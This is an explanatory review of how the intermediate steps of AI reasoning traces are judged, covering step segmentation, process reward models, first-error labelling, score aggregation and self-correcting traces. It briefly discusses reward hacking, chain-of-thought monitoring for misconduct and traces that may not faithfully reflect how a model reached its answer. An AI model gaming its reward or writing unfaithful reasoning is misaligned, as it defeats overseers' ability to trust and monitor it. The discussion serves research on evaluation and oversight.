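# Evaluating the Intermediate Reasoning Steps of AI Reasoning Models

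## What a reasoning trace is and what can be asked of its steps

A reasoning model is a language model that has learned, largely through reinforcement learning, to write an extended chain of thought before it answers. Given a mathematics problem or a bug in a program, it restates the question, tries an approach, checks a result, and sometimes gives up and tries another. The reasoning trace is everything the model writes between the question and the answer.

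Because the trace is text, people and other models can check it, but researchers disagree about what to check. An evaluator can judge every step, judge only the steps where the model adopts or drops a hypothesis, score each step by whether it makes a correct answer more likely, or grade only the result. Choosing among these approaches requires some idea of what counts as a step and what makes one good.

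### From short solutions to long traces

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. A standard model computes each token in one pass through its layers, and the number of layers is the same for easy and hard problems. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) explains why this fixed depth is a handicap by treating reasoning as search. A search moves through states $s_1, s_2, \ldots$, computing each from the one before, and halts at the first state that meets the goal. Both the next move and the stopping point depend on what the search has found so far, so the number of moves can't be fixed in advance, and a single pass can make only a limited number of them. The model gets around this limit by writing down an intermediate result and continuing from there, but any mistake it writes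 also becomes input to everything after it.

Models wrote chains of thought before there were reasoning models, but most of the chains researchers studied from 2022 to 2024 were short and linear. *Towards Reasoning Era* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2025) defines a short chain as a sequence of logical nodes $n_1 \to n_2 \to \dots \to n_k$ in which $k$ stays under a low bound, each node leads only to the next, and no node occurs twice. In a long chain, the bound is far higher, one node can branch into several others, and the model can return to an earlier node to check it or start again from it. OpenAI's developer guide, *Reasoning models*, gives the length of a reasoning model's chain as a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens.

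A short chain doesn't backtrack, so an error in it generally goes uncorrected, whereas an error in a long trace may be a hypothesis that the model rejects two sentences later.

### A worked example

A small puzzle is enough to show the parts. A two-digit number has digits that sum to 9, and reversing the digits adds 27. What is the number? Suppose a model writes:

1. "Perhaps it is 27."
2. "Reversed it is 72, and 72 - 27 = 27."
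3. "No, that is 45, so 27 fails."
4. "Reversing adds 9(b - a), so b - a = 3."
5. "With a + b = 9, a = 3 and b = 6."
6. "The number is 36."

The answer is right, since 63 - 36 = 27. Step 1 is a sensible guess, because 2 and 7 sum to 9. Step 2 contains an arithmetic error that happens to make the guess look correct. Step 3 is a retraction that corrects the subtraction and drops the guess. Steps 4 and 5 are the derivation. With $a$ as the tens digit and $b$ as the units digit, the number is $10a + b$ and its reversal is $10b + a$, so the difference is $9(b - a)$, which must equal 27. Step 6 is the commitment to an answer.

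A choice point is a step at which the model adopts, rejects or commits to a hypothesis. The guess, the retraction and the final commitment all qualify. Step 4, where the model switches from guessing to algebra, arguably qualifies too, but the definition leaves this unclear.

*ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that assigns each step an operation, such as assuming a hypothesis, verifying a result, pruning a branch, deriving something new or confirming an answer. These operations fit the example closely. The system also builds a tree of what the model has established so far. In a tree, step 4 would branch from the original problem rather than follow the failed guess, because the algebra does not use 27.

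### Where one step ends and the next begins

The example was already divided into steps, but real traces are continuous text. *TRACES* (2026) lists four ways of dividing them: by token or sentence, by paragraph, by special markers that the model produces between thoughts, and by asking a model to divide the text. It finds no agreement in the literature on what a step is. Traces are usually split at paragraph breaks. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses this method but notes that there are still few direct tests of segmentation.

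Some evidence supports using the paragraph as the unit. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) sorted segments of traces by the kind of mental process they show and found exactly one kind in 82.2% of paragraphs. On a sample of 100 traces, splitting by sentence instead raised the share of single-process segments from 73.2% to 89.0%, but it also raised the number of segments to annotate from 111.7 to 182.3 per trace. The paragraph is therefore a decent unit for classifying what the model is doing. These figures don't show whether a paragraph holds a single claim that a judge could call true or false, which is a harder test.

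Line breaks do worse on that harder test. Models often put a blank line before and after an equation, and *StepWiser* (2025) shows that splitting there separates the equation from the sentence that explains it. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) adds that breaks can fall in the middle of a code snippet, a derivation of several lines or a list of cases. Models also differ in how freely they use line breaks, which Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, attribute to the format of the models' training data. Splitting at line breaks can therefore produce large steps for one model and tiny ones for another.

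The other ways of dividing a trace into steps also have drawbacks. *Beyond the Last Answer* (2025) splits at words that signal reflection, correction or a new approach, which suits a study of changes of direction but leaves a long derivation in one piece. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) splits by a token budget, which is robust but can end a step in the middle of an inference. *StepWiser* trains the model to mark off its own steps, each a complete logical leap. This comes closest to what a logician would want, but it requires extra training.

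How a trace is divided into steps can determine whether any step counts as wrong. If steps 1 to 3 of the puzzle are merged into one paragraph, that paragraph correctly eliminates 27, with the false subtraction made and corrected inside it. If the trace is divided by claim, step 2 becomes a true statement (27 reversed is 72) and a false one (72 - 27 = 27). The same text therefore has no step with a wrong conclusion when divided by paragraph, one in six when divided into the numbered steps, and one in nine when divided by claim. A score that averages over steps, or takes the lowest, changes with the division.

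### Four questions about a step

Lee and Hockenmaier rightly note that the terminology for judging steps is not standardised. Their scheme has four criteria: groundedness (the step is true to the information in the question), validity (it contains no error), coherence (earlier steps supply what it needs) and utility (it contributes to a correct answer). Four slightly different questions matter most in the dispute over what to check.

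**Is it valid?** A valid step follows from the problem and from what the trace has already established. Step 4 is valid, but step 2 is not. Whether the guess of 27 in step 1 is valid depends on how strictly one reads "follows". Lee and Hockenmaier report that some researchers require the earlier steps to entail the new one, while others require only that they not contradict it. Nothing entails 27, and although the problem rules it out, nothing the model has worked out by that point does.

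**Is it relevant?** *What Defines Good Reasoning in LLMs?* (Do, Hwang et al., 2025) calls a step relevant if it is grounded in the question and addresses a necessary part of the solution. If the model had remarked that 36 is a perfect square, the remark would have been valid but irrelevant. The botched subtraction is relevant but invalid, because the model is right to test its guess but gets the test wrong. For the study, mathematics educators labeled each step for relevance and coherence. Some solutions to school-level problems contained at least one invalid step. Of these, the ones whose steps were all relevant and coherent still reached the right answer 52% of the time, compared with 24% for the rest. The comparison rests on about fifty short, flawed solutions from older models, so the size of the gap deserves little weight.

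**Does it raise the chance of success?** To measure this, evaluators sample rollouts, which are fresh completions from a given point in the trace, and count how many reach the right answer. The share that succeed is the value of that point, and a step's advantage is the change in value it brings. Suppose the model had written "27 is 3 cubed, so the digits differ by 3" in place of step 4. This reasoning is worthless, yet nearly every continuation would reach 36. Step 6 is valid but adds almost nothing to the chance of success, because the digits are already known. It is not rare for bad reasoning to reach the right answer. Lee and Hockenmaier cite ProcessBench, a test set of solutions with human error labels, in which 51.8% of the traces with correct answers on olympiad-level problems were invalid.

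**Is it faithful?** Written steps are faithful if they reflect what actually led the model to its answer. This is the sense that matters to anyone who reads a trace to learn how a model works, but some authors use the word for logical consistency with the question and the earlier text, which is close to validity. Suppose the model had seen this puzzle in training and had the answer, 36, from the start. Steps 4 and 5 would be just as valid and relevant, but they would not show how the model got its answer. The error in step 2, meanwhile, could be a faithful record of a miscalculation. Nobody can tell these cases apart by reading the six lines, so researchers need experiments that change the trace or the prompt.

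### Is this step good?

Annotation guidelines differ on how to label the steps that follow a mistake. Under a common rule, first-error labelling, annotators mark steps as correct up to the first mistake, then reject or ignore everything after it. *AutoPRM* (2024) uses the strict form of this rule and marks every later step incorrect.

| Step | Role | Valid? | Likely effect on the chance of success | Strict first-error label |
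|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | guess | not derived, not yet contradicted | small | correct, or first error |
| 2 | error | no | down, if the model goes on to trust it | incorrect |
| 3 | retraction | yes | back up | incorrect |
| 4 | derivation | yes | up | incorrect |
| 5 | derivation | yes | up a little | incorrect |
| 6 | commitment | yes | almost none | incorrect |

Four sound steps, including those that make up the entire solution, get the same label as the false subtraction. It is also unclear which step contains the first error. *AutoPRM* borrows a definition under which a significant error is either incorrect reasoning or a step that puts the right answer out of reach until the model revises it. Guessing 27 arguably puts the right answer out of reach in this way, so it could count as the first error.

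*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), the OpenAI paper behind a large set of human step labels, used three grades: positive, neutral and negative. A neutral step is appropriate, reasonable, correct and easy to verify. A positive step also progresses towards the solution, and any other step is negative. Each grade therefore combines validity and progress. In the project's second phase, the task ended at the first negative step, so a labeller who rejected a subtraction would never have reached a later step that retracted it. The rubric of *VersaPRM* (2025) is more lenient towards long traces. A good step can correct an earlier mistake, and a logical approach is acceptable even if it turns out to lead the wrong way.

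How a step is judged can also depend on whether the judge knows the final answer. The *Let's Verify* labellers could see it, and anyone who knows that the answer is 36 knows that the guess "Perhaps it is 27" is wrong. Do and colleagues show their judges only the question and the steps so far, and on that evidence the guess is reasonable to try.

All of this also applies beyond toy puzzles. In a logic-grid trace that Li and colleagues examine, a model trained to score steps failed to flag step 90, a deduction that contradicted an assumption the reasoning model was still making. It did flag step 112, where the reasoning model correctly abandoned that assumption.

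### What the feedback is for

Outcome supervision gives a model training feedback on its final answer only; process supervision gives feedback on individual steps. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the two rewards, for a question $x$, steps $z_1, \ldots, z_T$ and an answer $y$, as

$$R_{\text{out}} = \mathbf{1}\{\text{Verifier}(x, y) = \text{correct}\}, \qquad R_{\text{proc}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(x, z_{1:t}).$$

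The outcome reward is 1 if the answer passes and 0 otherwise. It is easy to compute wherever a program can check answers, but it gives the false subtraction the same credit as the algebra. The process reward can score them differently, but it is harder to collect. A badly specified process reward is also easier to exploit through reward hacking, which means raising the measured score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Because the process reward is a sum over steps, every problem in deciding how to divide a trace into steps affects it too.

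Judgements about steps have four uses, including training and choosing among answers. In best-of-N selection, a model samples N solutions and an evaluator, often a process reward model (a model trained to score steps), picks the one to keep. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu et al., 2025) describes this as the early use of such models, with guided search and reinforcement learning built on top of it. For selection, a score only has to rank right answers above wrong ones.

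To diagnose errors, Li and colleagues want to know which step failed and why, and whether that kind of failure leads to wrong answers or only wastes tokens. A label on the wrong step is close to useless for this purpose.

Monitoring a trace has a different purpose, which is to catch misconduct. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes universal monitoring of that model's activity inside the company, including its chains of thought, with alerts to people who can stop the work. Monitorability is how far an overseer can detect a model's conduct and intentions by reading its trace. It depends much more on faithfulness than on validity, because a plan to cheat can be logically valid.

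### Who can read the traces

OpenAI can run such a monitor because it has the raw text. According to its developer guide, customers can request a summary but cannot see the reasoning tokens themselves. Google likewise provides summaries of its models' raw thoughts. Anthropic's *Thinking*, the equivalent page for Claude, states, "No display setting returns the raw chain of thought." The company's newest models return no thinking text by default, and if a user requests a summary, a separate model writes it.

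A summary of a reasoning trace is poorly suited to evaluating individual steps because it can omit them. A fair summary of the puzzle trace might be "set up two equations for the digits and solved them", which leaves out the guess, the error and the retraction. Even the raw text may come to record less of a model's reasoning. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, which can pass through the same layers repeatedly before writing a token, and that safety experts feared other companies would take the technique further.

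Most experiments on reasoning steps therefore use open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters for anyone to run. OpenAI has one such family, gpt-oss, and its guide to handling the raw chain of thought covers how to pass on text that OpenAI withholds for its hosted models. With the weights, a researcher can read the full trace, stop it at any sentence, change a line and sample a hundred continuations. However, the models are often small. Li and colleagues' main results come from Qwen3-8B, which has about eight billion parameters, and outsiders mostly cannot check whether findings at that scale hold for the systems that companies sell.

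## The case for judging every step

The most demanding approach is to check the whole reasoning trace. Nwadike and colleagues defend a current version of this view. They call a trace valid when each step is correct under the rules of its domain and the steps agree with one another and with the conclusion. A grader who sees only the answer, they argue, can't tell whether a model worked the problem out, remembered it from training, or matched the wording of the question to a likely reply. When the answer is wrong, the grader also doesn't know where to look for the error.

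### Why a right answer is not enough

Right answers from unsound reasoning are common, at least in hard mathematics. In *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), models trained with outcome rewards got 117 of 146 olympiad-type problems right, but human graders found sound reasoning behind only 49.6% of those answers. In one group of 31 problems, the models got 13 right, none with sound reasoning. Incomplete arguments counted as unsound, as did false ones, so a more lenient grader would report a higher figure. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), Zhang, Zheng and colleagues had people read right-answer solutions from a small mathematics model, and the share with errors in the working was higher for olympiad-level problems than for school problems.

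*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes six ways this happens. In a "miracle step", the solution reaches a crucial result or the answer with no reasoning that the annotators could follow.

Some cases are less serious than they look. *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning over a supplied text, reports that 49.5% of traces with at least one step unsupported by the text still end in the right answer. Sometimes the model relies on memorised knowledge that happens to be correct. In other traces, it makes an unsupported claim and later corrects it, so the answer rests on good reasoning even though the bad step remains in the trace.

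The second argument for checking every step is that errors spread, so one wrong number can spoil a page of otherwise careful work. Nwadike and colleagues add that a wrong step can do harm even when the answer is right, because people and programs use the steps too. A student may learn the false rule, and a software agent may act on the wrong intermediate result before it reaches the final answer.

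Step labels also give a model more to learn from than a final verdict does. On a hard problem, most of the solutions a model samples go wrong somewhere, so labeling one more of them wrong adds little information. *Let's Verify Step by Step* argues that step labels show how much of a solution was right and exactly where it failed, which a model given only the final verdict has to infer.

### 800,000 labels

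In 2023 it was unclear whether this extra precision was worth the effort. A year earlier, Uesato and colleagues had compared process and outcome supervision on grade-school mathematics and found roughly equal final performance. OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* repeated the comparison with a stronger base model (GPT-4, before any training on human preferences), harder problems from the MATH dataset, and far more human feedback.

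The team first fine-tuned the model to write one step per line. People then graded each step as positive, neutral or negative. The neutral grade let the researchers decide later whether to count doubtful steps as positive or negative. The training set, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. To qualify, a labeller had to match the researchers' labels on at least 75% of 30 trial questions. That threshold is not very high, which suggests that people can disagree about how to label steps even in short solutions.

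The researchers kept retraining the process reward model (PRM) and had people label the solutions it rated most highly among those with wrong answers, since each of these had to contain a mistake that the PRM had missed. They estimated from smaller experiments that selecting solutions this way makes labelling 2.6 times as efficient.

In the main test, the generator wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 held-out problems, and each evaluator picked one solution per problem. The PRM's picks were correct 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for an outcome reward model, which is trained only on whether the final answer is correct, and 69.6% for choosing the most common answer. The PRM's lead grew with the number of candidate solutions. On recent exam questions in calculus, chemistry, physics and competition mathematics, which the models could not have seen in training, the PRM scored 72.9% and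 the outcome model 63.8%.

The two reward models had learned from different data, so the main comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the type of supervision. The team therefore ran a smaller comparison in which the large PRM replaced the human labellers and only the type of supervision varied. Process supervision gave better results at every amount of data. Within outcome supervision, a small model learned more when the large PRM judged whole solutions than when a program checked the final answer. The researchers attribute this to the PRM rejecting solutions that reach the right answer through wrong reasoning.

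All of this concerns choosing among finished solutions. The case for process supervision in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, also covers how models are trained. *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), OpenAI's announcement of the work, argues that rewarding each correct step trains a model to produce a chain of thought that people endorse, whereas outcome supervision may reward a process that nobody would approve of. Safer methods often reduce performance, a loss known as an alignment tax, but here the safer method appeared to improve it. However, the team never trained the generator against the PRM, so the experiment could not show what a model does when step scores become its reward. OpenAI also acknowledged that nobody knew how far the results would apply beyond mathematics.

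### Learning from the labels

A PRM reads the problem and the solution and, at the end of each step $t$, gives a probability $p_t$ that the step is correct. Training compares this score with the label $y_t$, which is 1 for a correct step and 0 for an incorrect one, through the cross-entropy loss:

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[\, y_t \log p_t + (1-y_t)\log(1-p_t) \,\right].$$

The loss is small when the score agrees with the label and grows quickly when the PRM is confident and wrong. *Let's Verify Step by Step* trains the PRM to predict a label token after each step. Zhang and colleagues instead replace the part of the model that predicts the next word with one that outputs a number.

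In the earlier puzzle of the two-digit number, the model guesses 27, botches a subtraction, retracts the guess, and then derives 36 by algebra. A PRM might give its six steps the (invented) scores 0.95, 0.10, 0.90, 0.95, 0.97 and 0.98. A person would probably call these scores good, since only the false subtraction scores low. If the labels mark only the subtraction as wrong, the total loss is 0.36. If they follow the strict form of first-error labelling and mark every later step as wrong too, the loss is 12.87, and training will push the PRM to give the retraction and the algebra lower scores. The milder form, which discards everything after the first error, gives a loss of 0.16 but teaches the PRM nothing about retractions, because none are labelled.

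*Let's Verify Step by Step* gives two practical reasons for stopping at the first mistake. It simplified the comparison with outcome supervision, because both methods then gave the same information about correct solutions, and for incorrect ones the step labels added only the location of the first error. It also kept labelling costs down.

Later researchers turned the convention into something more like a principle. Zhang and colleagues drop the steps after an error on the grounds that their validity no longer matters, and *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) keeps first-error labels because the correctness of a later step may be ambiguous. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, give the fullest defence. Later steps inherit the error, they argue, so whether such a step is correct on its own is "ill-defined". They attach labels to prefixes instead, meaning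 the first $t$ steps taken together. Let $y(\tau_{:t})$ be 1 if the prefix contains an error and 0 if it doesn't (the reverse of the coding above). Adding steps can't remove an error from a prefix, so

$$y(\tau_{:t+1}) \ge y(\tau_{:t}), \qquad y(\tau) = \max_t\, y(\tau_{:t}).$$

A chain of reasoning is only as strong as its weakest step, which is easy to see in short, linear solutions. If step 2 gets a number wrong and step 3 correctly doubles it, there is no good answer to whether step 3 is "correct".

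Human step labels are expensive, so Jia and colleagues train their PRM without them. Their model estimates an error probability $p_t$ for each prefix, combines these into one prediction for the whole solution, and learns from whether the final answer was right. The combination is a weighted sum in which prefix $t$ has a weight proportional to $e^{p_t/\alpha}$, so a small $\alpha$ lets the worst-looking prefix dominate and a large one approaches a plain average. In their main experiments $\alpha$ is 1, so the worst-looking prefix counts at most about 2.7 times as much as the best-looking one, which is closer to an average than the name "weakest link" suggests. The method on average beats others that learn only from final answers, but trails PRMs trained on human step labels. It also has to treat every solution with a right answer as free of errors. Jia and colleagues list this assumption as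 a limitation, and it is awkward because the case for judging steps starts from the unreliability of right answers.

### From step scores to one verdict

To choose between solutions, an evaluator has to turn many step scores into one number. *Let's Verify Step by Step* multiplies them, which gives the probability that every step is correct if one treats the scores as independent. Taking the minimum is the obvious alternative. For the puzzle, the rules give very different verdicts:

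| Rule | Score for the puzzle trace |
|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.10 |
| Product | about 0.08 |
| Last step | 0.98 |

Suppose this trace is compared with a solution that reaches a wrong answer through one bad step. The PRM gives that step a moderately low 0.30 and every other step at least 0.95. The minimum rule keeps the wrong solution, and so does the product rule if that solution is about as short as the puzzle trace. These rules can therefore discard the right answer even when the PRM scores every step of the puzzle sensibly, because they still penalize an error that the model has already fixed.

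In OpenAI's experiment, the method of combining step scores hardly mattered. Taking the product or the minimum, with neutral steps counted either way, gave results between 77.4% and 78.2%. But those solutions were short and did not come from a reasoning model. The researchers noted that the product is slightly biased against solutions with more steps, and this bias becomes large in a long trace. A hundred flawless steps scored 0.99 each have a product of only 0.37.

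The right rule for combining step scores also depends on what the scores mean. Zhang and colleagues found that the product and the minimum work better for PRMs trained on human or model judgements of each step. The last score works better for PRMs trained on labels from rollouts, whose scores estimate the chance of eventual success. They also found that in several open PRMs, the lowest score fell on the final step in more than 40% of solutions. Since the final step usually contains the answer, these PRMs were often scoring the outcome rather than the process.

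Researchers who report on the quality of a model's reasoning face the same choice. Nwadike and colleagues rank claims about reasoning by the evidence behind them, with answer accuracy at the bottom, unchecked traces above it, and traces with verified steps at the top. For the top level they propose two measures. Suppose that $c_j$ of the $T_j$ steps in trace $j$ pass a check. Over $N$ traces, the measures are

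$$\text{SVR} = \frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{c_1}{T_1} + \dots + \frac{c_N}{T_N}\right), \qquad \text{VSR} = \frac{\left|\{\, j : c_j = T_j \,\}\right|}{N}.$$

The step validity rate (SVR) is the average share of valid steps in a trace, and the verified solution rate (VSR) is the share of traces with no invalid steps. If we accept the guess, five of the puzzle trace's six steps are valid, so it contributes 0.83 to the SVR and 0 to the VSR.

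### Traces that correct themselves

The main objection to weakest-link judging is that reasoning models routinely make mistakes and then fix them. Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*, tested how PRMs cope with this. They gathered two sets of solutions, all with right final answers. In one set every step was correct, while in the other the model had made errors along the way and corrected them. Three open PRMs had to decide whether each solution was correct, with these accuracies:

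| PRM | Error-free solutions | Self-correcting solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
| MathShepherd-PRM-7B | 79% | 27% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% |

The solutions in the second set do contain false steps, so a defender of first-error labelling could fairly say that a PRM should mark them down if its purpose is to find errors. But when a PRM is used to choose which solution to keep, rejecting 73% of the self-corrected right answers, as MathShepherd did, is a serious failure. First-error labelling doesn't fully explain that failure, since MathShepherd's labels came from rollouts.

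Yang and colleagues still want to judge every step, but they change how steps are labeled. They label a step incorrect if it builds on an earlier mistake (error propagation), and correct if it fixes the mistake or starts a new, error-free approach (error cessation).

Their worked example is a question about which of five runners had the second-highest average speed. At step 5 the model divides time by distance, so Briana, who ran 4 units of distance in 2.5 units of time, gets a speed of 0.625. Steps 6 and 7 use that number to rank the runners and put Carla second. Step 8 is meant to be a recheck, but it repeats the inverted division and concludes that the calculations are correct. At step 9 the model corrects Briana's speed to 1.6, and the last steps give her as the answer. The new rules mark steps 5 to 8 as incorrect and the other seven as correct, whereas strict first-error labelling would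 also mark steps 9 to 11 as incorrect.

Step 8 looks like reflection but corrects nothing, so a PRM that had merely learned to reward phrases like "let's recheck" would misjudge it. Step 6 is more debatable, because the model also works out three other runners' speeds there, more or less correctly, and a finer division into steps would have given the model credit for those.

To apply the rules at scale, the team had OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, label the steps, then trained a PRM with seven billion parameters on the labeled steps. Human checkers accepted 96.3% of o1's labels, against 72.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 66.8% for GPT-4o, so the method depends on a strong labeling model.

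On a step-level test, the new PRM reached an F1 score of 0.828, against 0.768 for the next best. F1 combines precision (the share of accepted steps that are correct) with recall (the share of correct steps that the PRM accepts). The runner-up, Qwen's PRM, accepted 97.2% of the correct steps, but only 63.4% of the steps it accepted were correct. Skywork's PRM rejected too many correct steps, accepting only 35.1% of them. The new PRM was more balanced, with 85.0% precision and 80.6% recall. However, the test favored the new PRM because the test labels followed the same two rules as its training labels, while the other PRMs were trained on different definitions of a correct step.

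The evidence that these labels help to select answers is weaker. The new PRM picked a right answer from 64 candidates on 81.6% of the MATH problems, 3.8 points more than the next best method. But the team ranked candidates by the score of the last step, and under their labelling instructions that step was correct exactly when the answer matched the reference. Much of the gain could therefore come from better grading of final answers. A closer test compared PRMs trained on the same solutions with and without the labels after the first error. With 64 candidates, the extra labels raised accuracy from 78.0% to 79.2% on MATH and from 20.0% to 23.3% on a 30-problem competition, where the gain was a single problem. When the PRM without these labels was trained on additional solutions to equalize the number of labels, it did as well on MATH. The later labels seem mostly to provide more training signal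 from each solution.

### Judging without hindsight

Another choice is how much of the trace a judge should see. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) has a model read past the step being judged and look for later corrections. If one of them repairs a flaw that began in that step, the step's label is changed to "incorrect". Finding errors this way takes little extra computation, since the reasoning model has already found them itself. But the instructions also count a "misleading direction" as a flaw, so the guess of 27 might be marked wrong merely because the reasoning model later dropped it.

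Do and colleagues, whose judges see only the question and the steps so far, take the opposite line. They call the method causal stepwise evaluation, or CaSE. For step $k$, with $Q$ as the question and $C_{<k}$ as the earlier steps, the judgement on an aspect such as relevance or coherence is

$$\text{Eval}_{\text{aspect}}(\text{Step}_k \mid Q, C_{<k}).$$

A judge who can read ahead has information the reasoning model lacked when it wrote the step. The judge may therefore condemn a reasonable guess that later proved wrong, or excuse an early flaw because the reasoning turned out well.

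Do and colleagues compared CaSE with judges that saw the whole solution, using human labels as the standard. CaSE helped most with judging correctness, especially for weak judges. On school problems, the accuracy of the small model Phi-3.5-mini rose from 59.2% to 85.6%, while GPT-4o's rose from 90.3% to 92.7%. Results for relevance and coherence were mixed, and some judges did slightly worse without the later steps. The solutions came from older mathematics models, so the experiment provides little evidence about long traces full of retractions, where hindsight would matter most. The team also used CaSE to select 1,000 solutions in which every step was relevant and coherent. Models fine-tuned on these did better than those fine-tuned on an established set of the same size.

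### Steps that a program can check

A model that judges steps may miss the same kinds of errors as the model that wrote them. Nwadike and colleagues therefore prefer mechanical checks where possible, such as running the arithmetic, checking a proof or replaying an agent's tool calls. They treat a model's judgement against a rubric as weaker evidence. But most traces are in ordinary prose, which a program can't check.

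Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues (2026), in *VeryTrace*, deal with this by translating the prose. First, a model reads the problem alone and lists its facts, assumptions and constraints. It doesn't see the trace at this stage, because a translator who has seen it might leave out a constraint that the trace breaks. The model then rewrites each step of the trace in a small formal language with four types of step:

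- COMPUTE carries out a calculation that a program can run.
- ASSUME brings in a premise from the problem.
- DEDUCE draws an inference from named premises, under a stated rule where one fits.
- CONCLUDE gives the answer.

A program reruns the calculations, tests the constraints it can evaluate, and confirms that no step relies on a later claim. A model checks the rest, one narrow question at a time. If any check fails, the original model gets a report identifying the faulty step and tries again, for up to five rounds.

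In the puzzle, the false subtraction would become a COMPUTE step with the expression 72 - 27 and a claimed result of 27, and the program would get 45. The opening guess is harder to classify, because ASSUME is for premises that come from the problem and none of the four types is meant for a hypothesis that the model may soon abandon. A trace also passes only if all its steps do, so it would fail if the translation kept an error that the model had already corrected. This matters less here than it would in selection, because a false alarm leads to another round of repair, which may well leave the right answer unchanged.

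Zhong and colleagues tested the system on competition mathematics, on planning a robot's route through a grid, and on working out family relationships from short stories. With Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking, an open-weight reasoning model, the results in per cent were:

| Method | Mathematics | Planning | Kinship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reasoning | 83.33 | 60.33 | 36.00 |
| Chain-of-Verification | 86.67 | 70.00 | 70.33 |
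| VeryTrace | 90.00 | 89.33 | 70.00 |

Chain-of-Verification is a prompting method in which the model writes questions to check its own draft. VeryTrace beat it by only one problem on the mathematics test, which had 30 problems. The planning results are the most convincing because there were 300 trials and a program can test the constraints at every move. The kinship stories require almost no computation, so nearly every check depends on a model's judgement, and there the formal language did no better than asking the model to question itself.

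## The case for judging only where a hypothesis is chosen

Much of a reasoning trace records a search, in which the model tries an idea, follows it for a few lines and drops it when it fails. A guess doesn't have to be true to be worth trying, and a judge who demands consistency from every trial may punish exploration. On this view, only the decision to keep a hypothesis, drop it or commit to it as the answer must be sound.

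### Guesses and decisions

In the puzzle of the two-digit number, nine numbers have digits that sum to 9, from 18 up to 90. A model that tests them in ascending order rejects 18, because reversing it adds 63, then rejects 27, because reversing it adds 45, and then finds 36. This method is slow but sound, yet a judge who treats "perhaps it is 18" and "perhaps it is 27" as false steps would count two errors. With $n$ candidates in random order, the model tries $(n-1)/2$ wrong ones on average before the right one, so the penalty grows with the number of candidates. A model could lower its penalty by guessing less, even on problems that can only be solved by guessing.

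People who want to judge every step can fairly reply that "Perhaps it is 27" asserts nothing false, and that mathematicians assume false things on purpose whenever they prove something by contradiction. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025), a scheme for labelling the structure of traces, gives each assumption a scope, and a judge then evaluates the statements inside that scope as if the assumption were true. "If the number is 27, its reversal is 72" is valid under this rule, although the number isn't 27. The two sides still disagree about real mistakes inside a trial that the model later abandons, such as the false subtraction in step 2 of the puzzle trace.

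Nobody seems to have defended judging reasoning only where a hypothesis is chosen. The closest argument comes from Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) in *ReasoningFlow*, a larger study with the same title as the 2025 paper. They write that deliberate errors following a false assumption "should be treated differently from normal errors", and that a judge of hypothetical reasoning could consider how plausible the assumption was or how thoroughly the model searched the alternatives. But they still want to evaluate steps, and to improve that evaluation by tracking where errors lead.

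Other researchers have built methods that work this way without arguing for the principle. *interwhen* (Bhat, Chanda and colleagues, 2026) checks only a model's current solution, although its stated goal is for certain properties to hold throughout the reasoning. Yang and colleagues' error-cessation rule gives credit for a fresh start after a mistake but still marks the mistake.

### A narrow reading and a wide one

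"Judge only the choice" could mean two quite different things. On the narrow reading, the judge checks the choosing step alone. On the wide reading, the judge also checks every step that the choice relies on. To put this more exactly, draw an arrow from one step to another whenever the later step uses the earlier one. Let $D$ be the set of choice points and $\text{Anc}(d)$ the set of steps from which arrows lead, directly or through other steps, to the choice $d$. The steps to check are then

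$$\text{narrow: } D, \qquad \text{wide: } D \cup \bigcup_{d \in D} \text{Anc}(d).$$

For the puzzle trace, the two readings compare with judging every step as follows:

| Step | Narrow | Wide | Every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Guess of 27 | worth trying? | worth trying? | valid? |
| 2. False subtraction | skip | skip | valid? |
| 3. Retraction | sound? | sound? | valid? |
| 4. Algebra | skip | valid? | valid? |
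| 5. Solving for the digits | skip | valid? | valid? |
| 6. Commitment to 36 | sound? | sound? | valid? |

On the wide reading, the judge checks steps 3 to 6 and forgives step 2, because the retraction depends on the corrected result of 45 and nothing else uses the false result. A judge who divides the trace by claim would forgive only the subtraction in step 2 and still check the true half, because the retraction uses it. The wide reading therefore differs from judging every step only in how it treats abandoned lines of thought.

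The narrow reading takes much less work than the wide one, but it is a much weaker check. It works for the puzzle because anyone can test 36 in a few seconds without looking at the algebra. But suppose the model had written "27 is 3 cubed, so the digits differ by 3" in place of step 4. The choice of 36 would still pass, and the judge would have learned no more about the reasoning than a grader of final answers does. When nobody can test the chosen hypothesis directly, as with most long proofs, the judge can decide whether the choice was sound only by examining what it rests on, which is already the wide reading.

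### Rejections need checking too

This approach is weakest when the model wrongly rejects a hypothesis. Suppose the model tries 36 first, writes "63 - 36 = 37, so 36 fails", and moves on. The subtraction error has made it discard the right answer, even though the error looks harmless because it is in an abandoned line of thought. The model may never return to a hypothesis it wrongly rejected, whereas it can still catch one it wrongly accepted when it checks its answer at the end.

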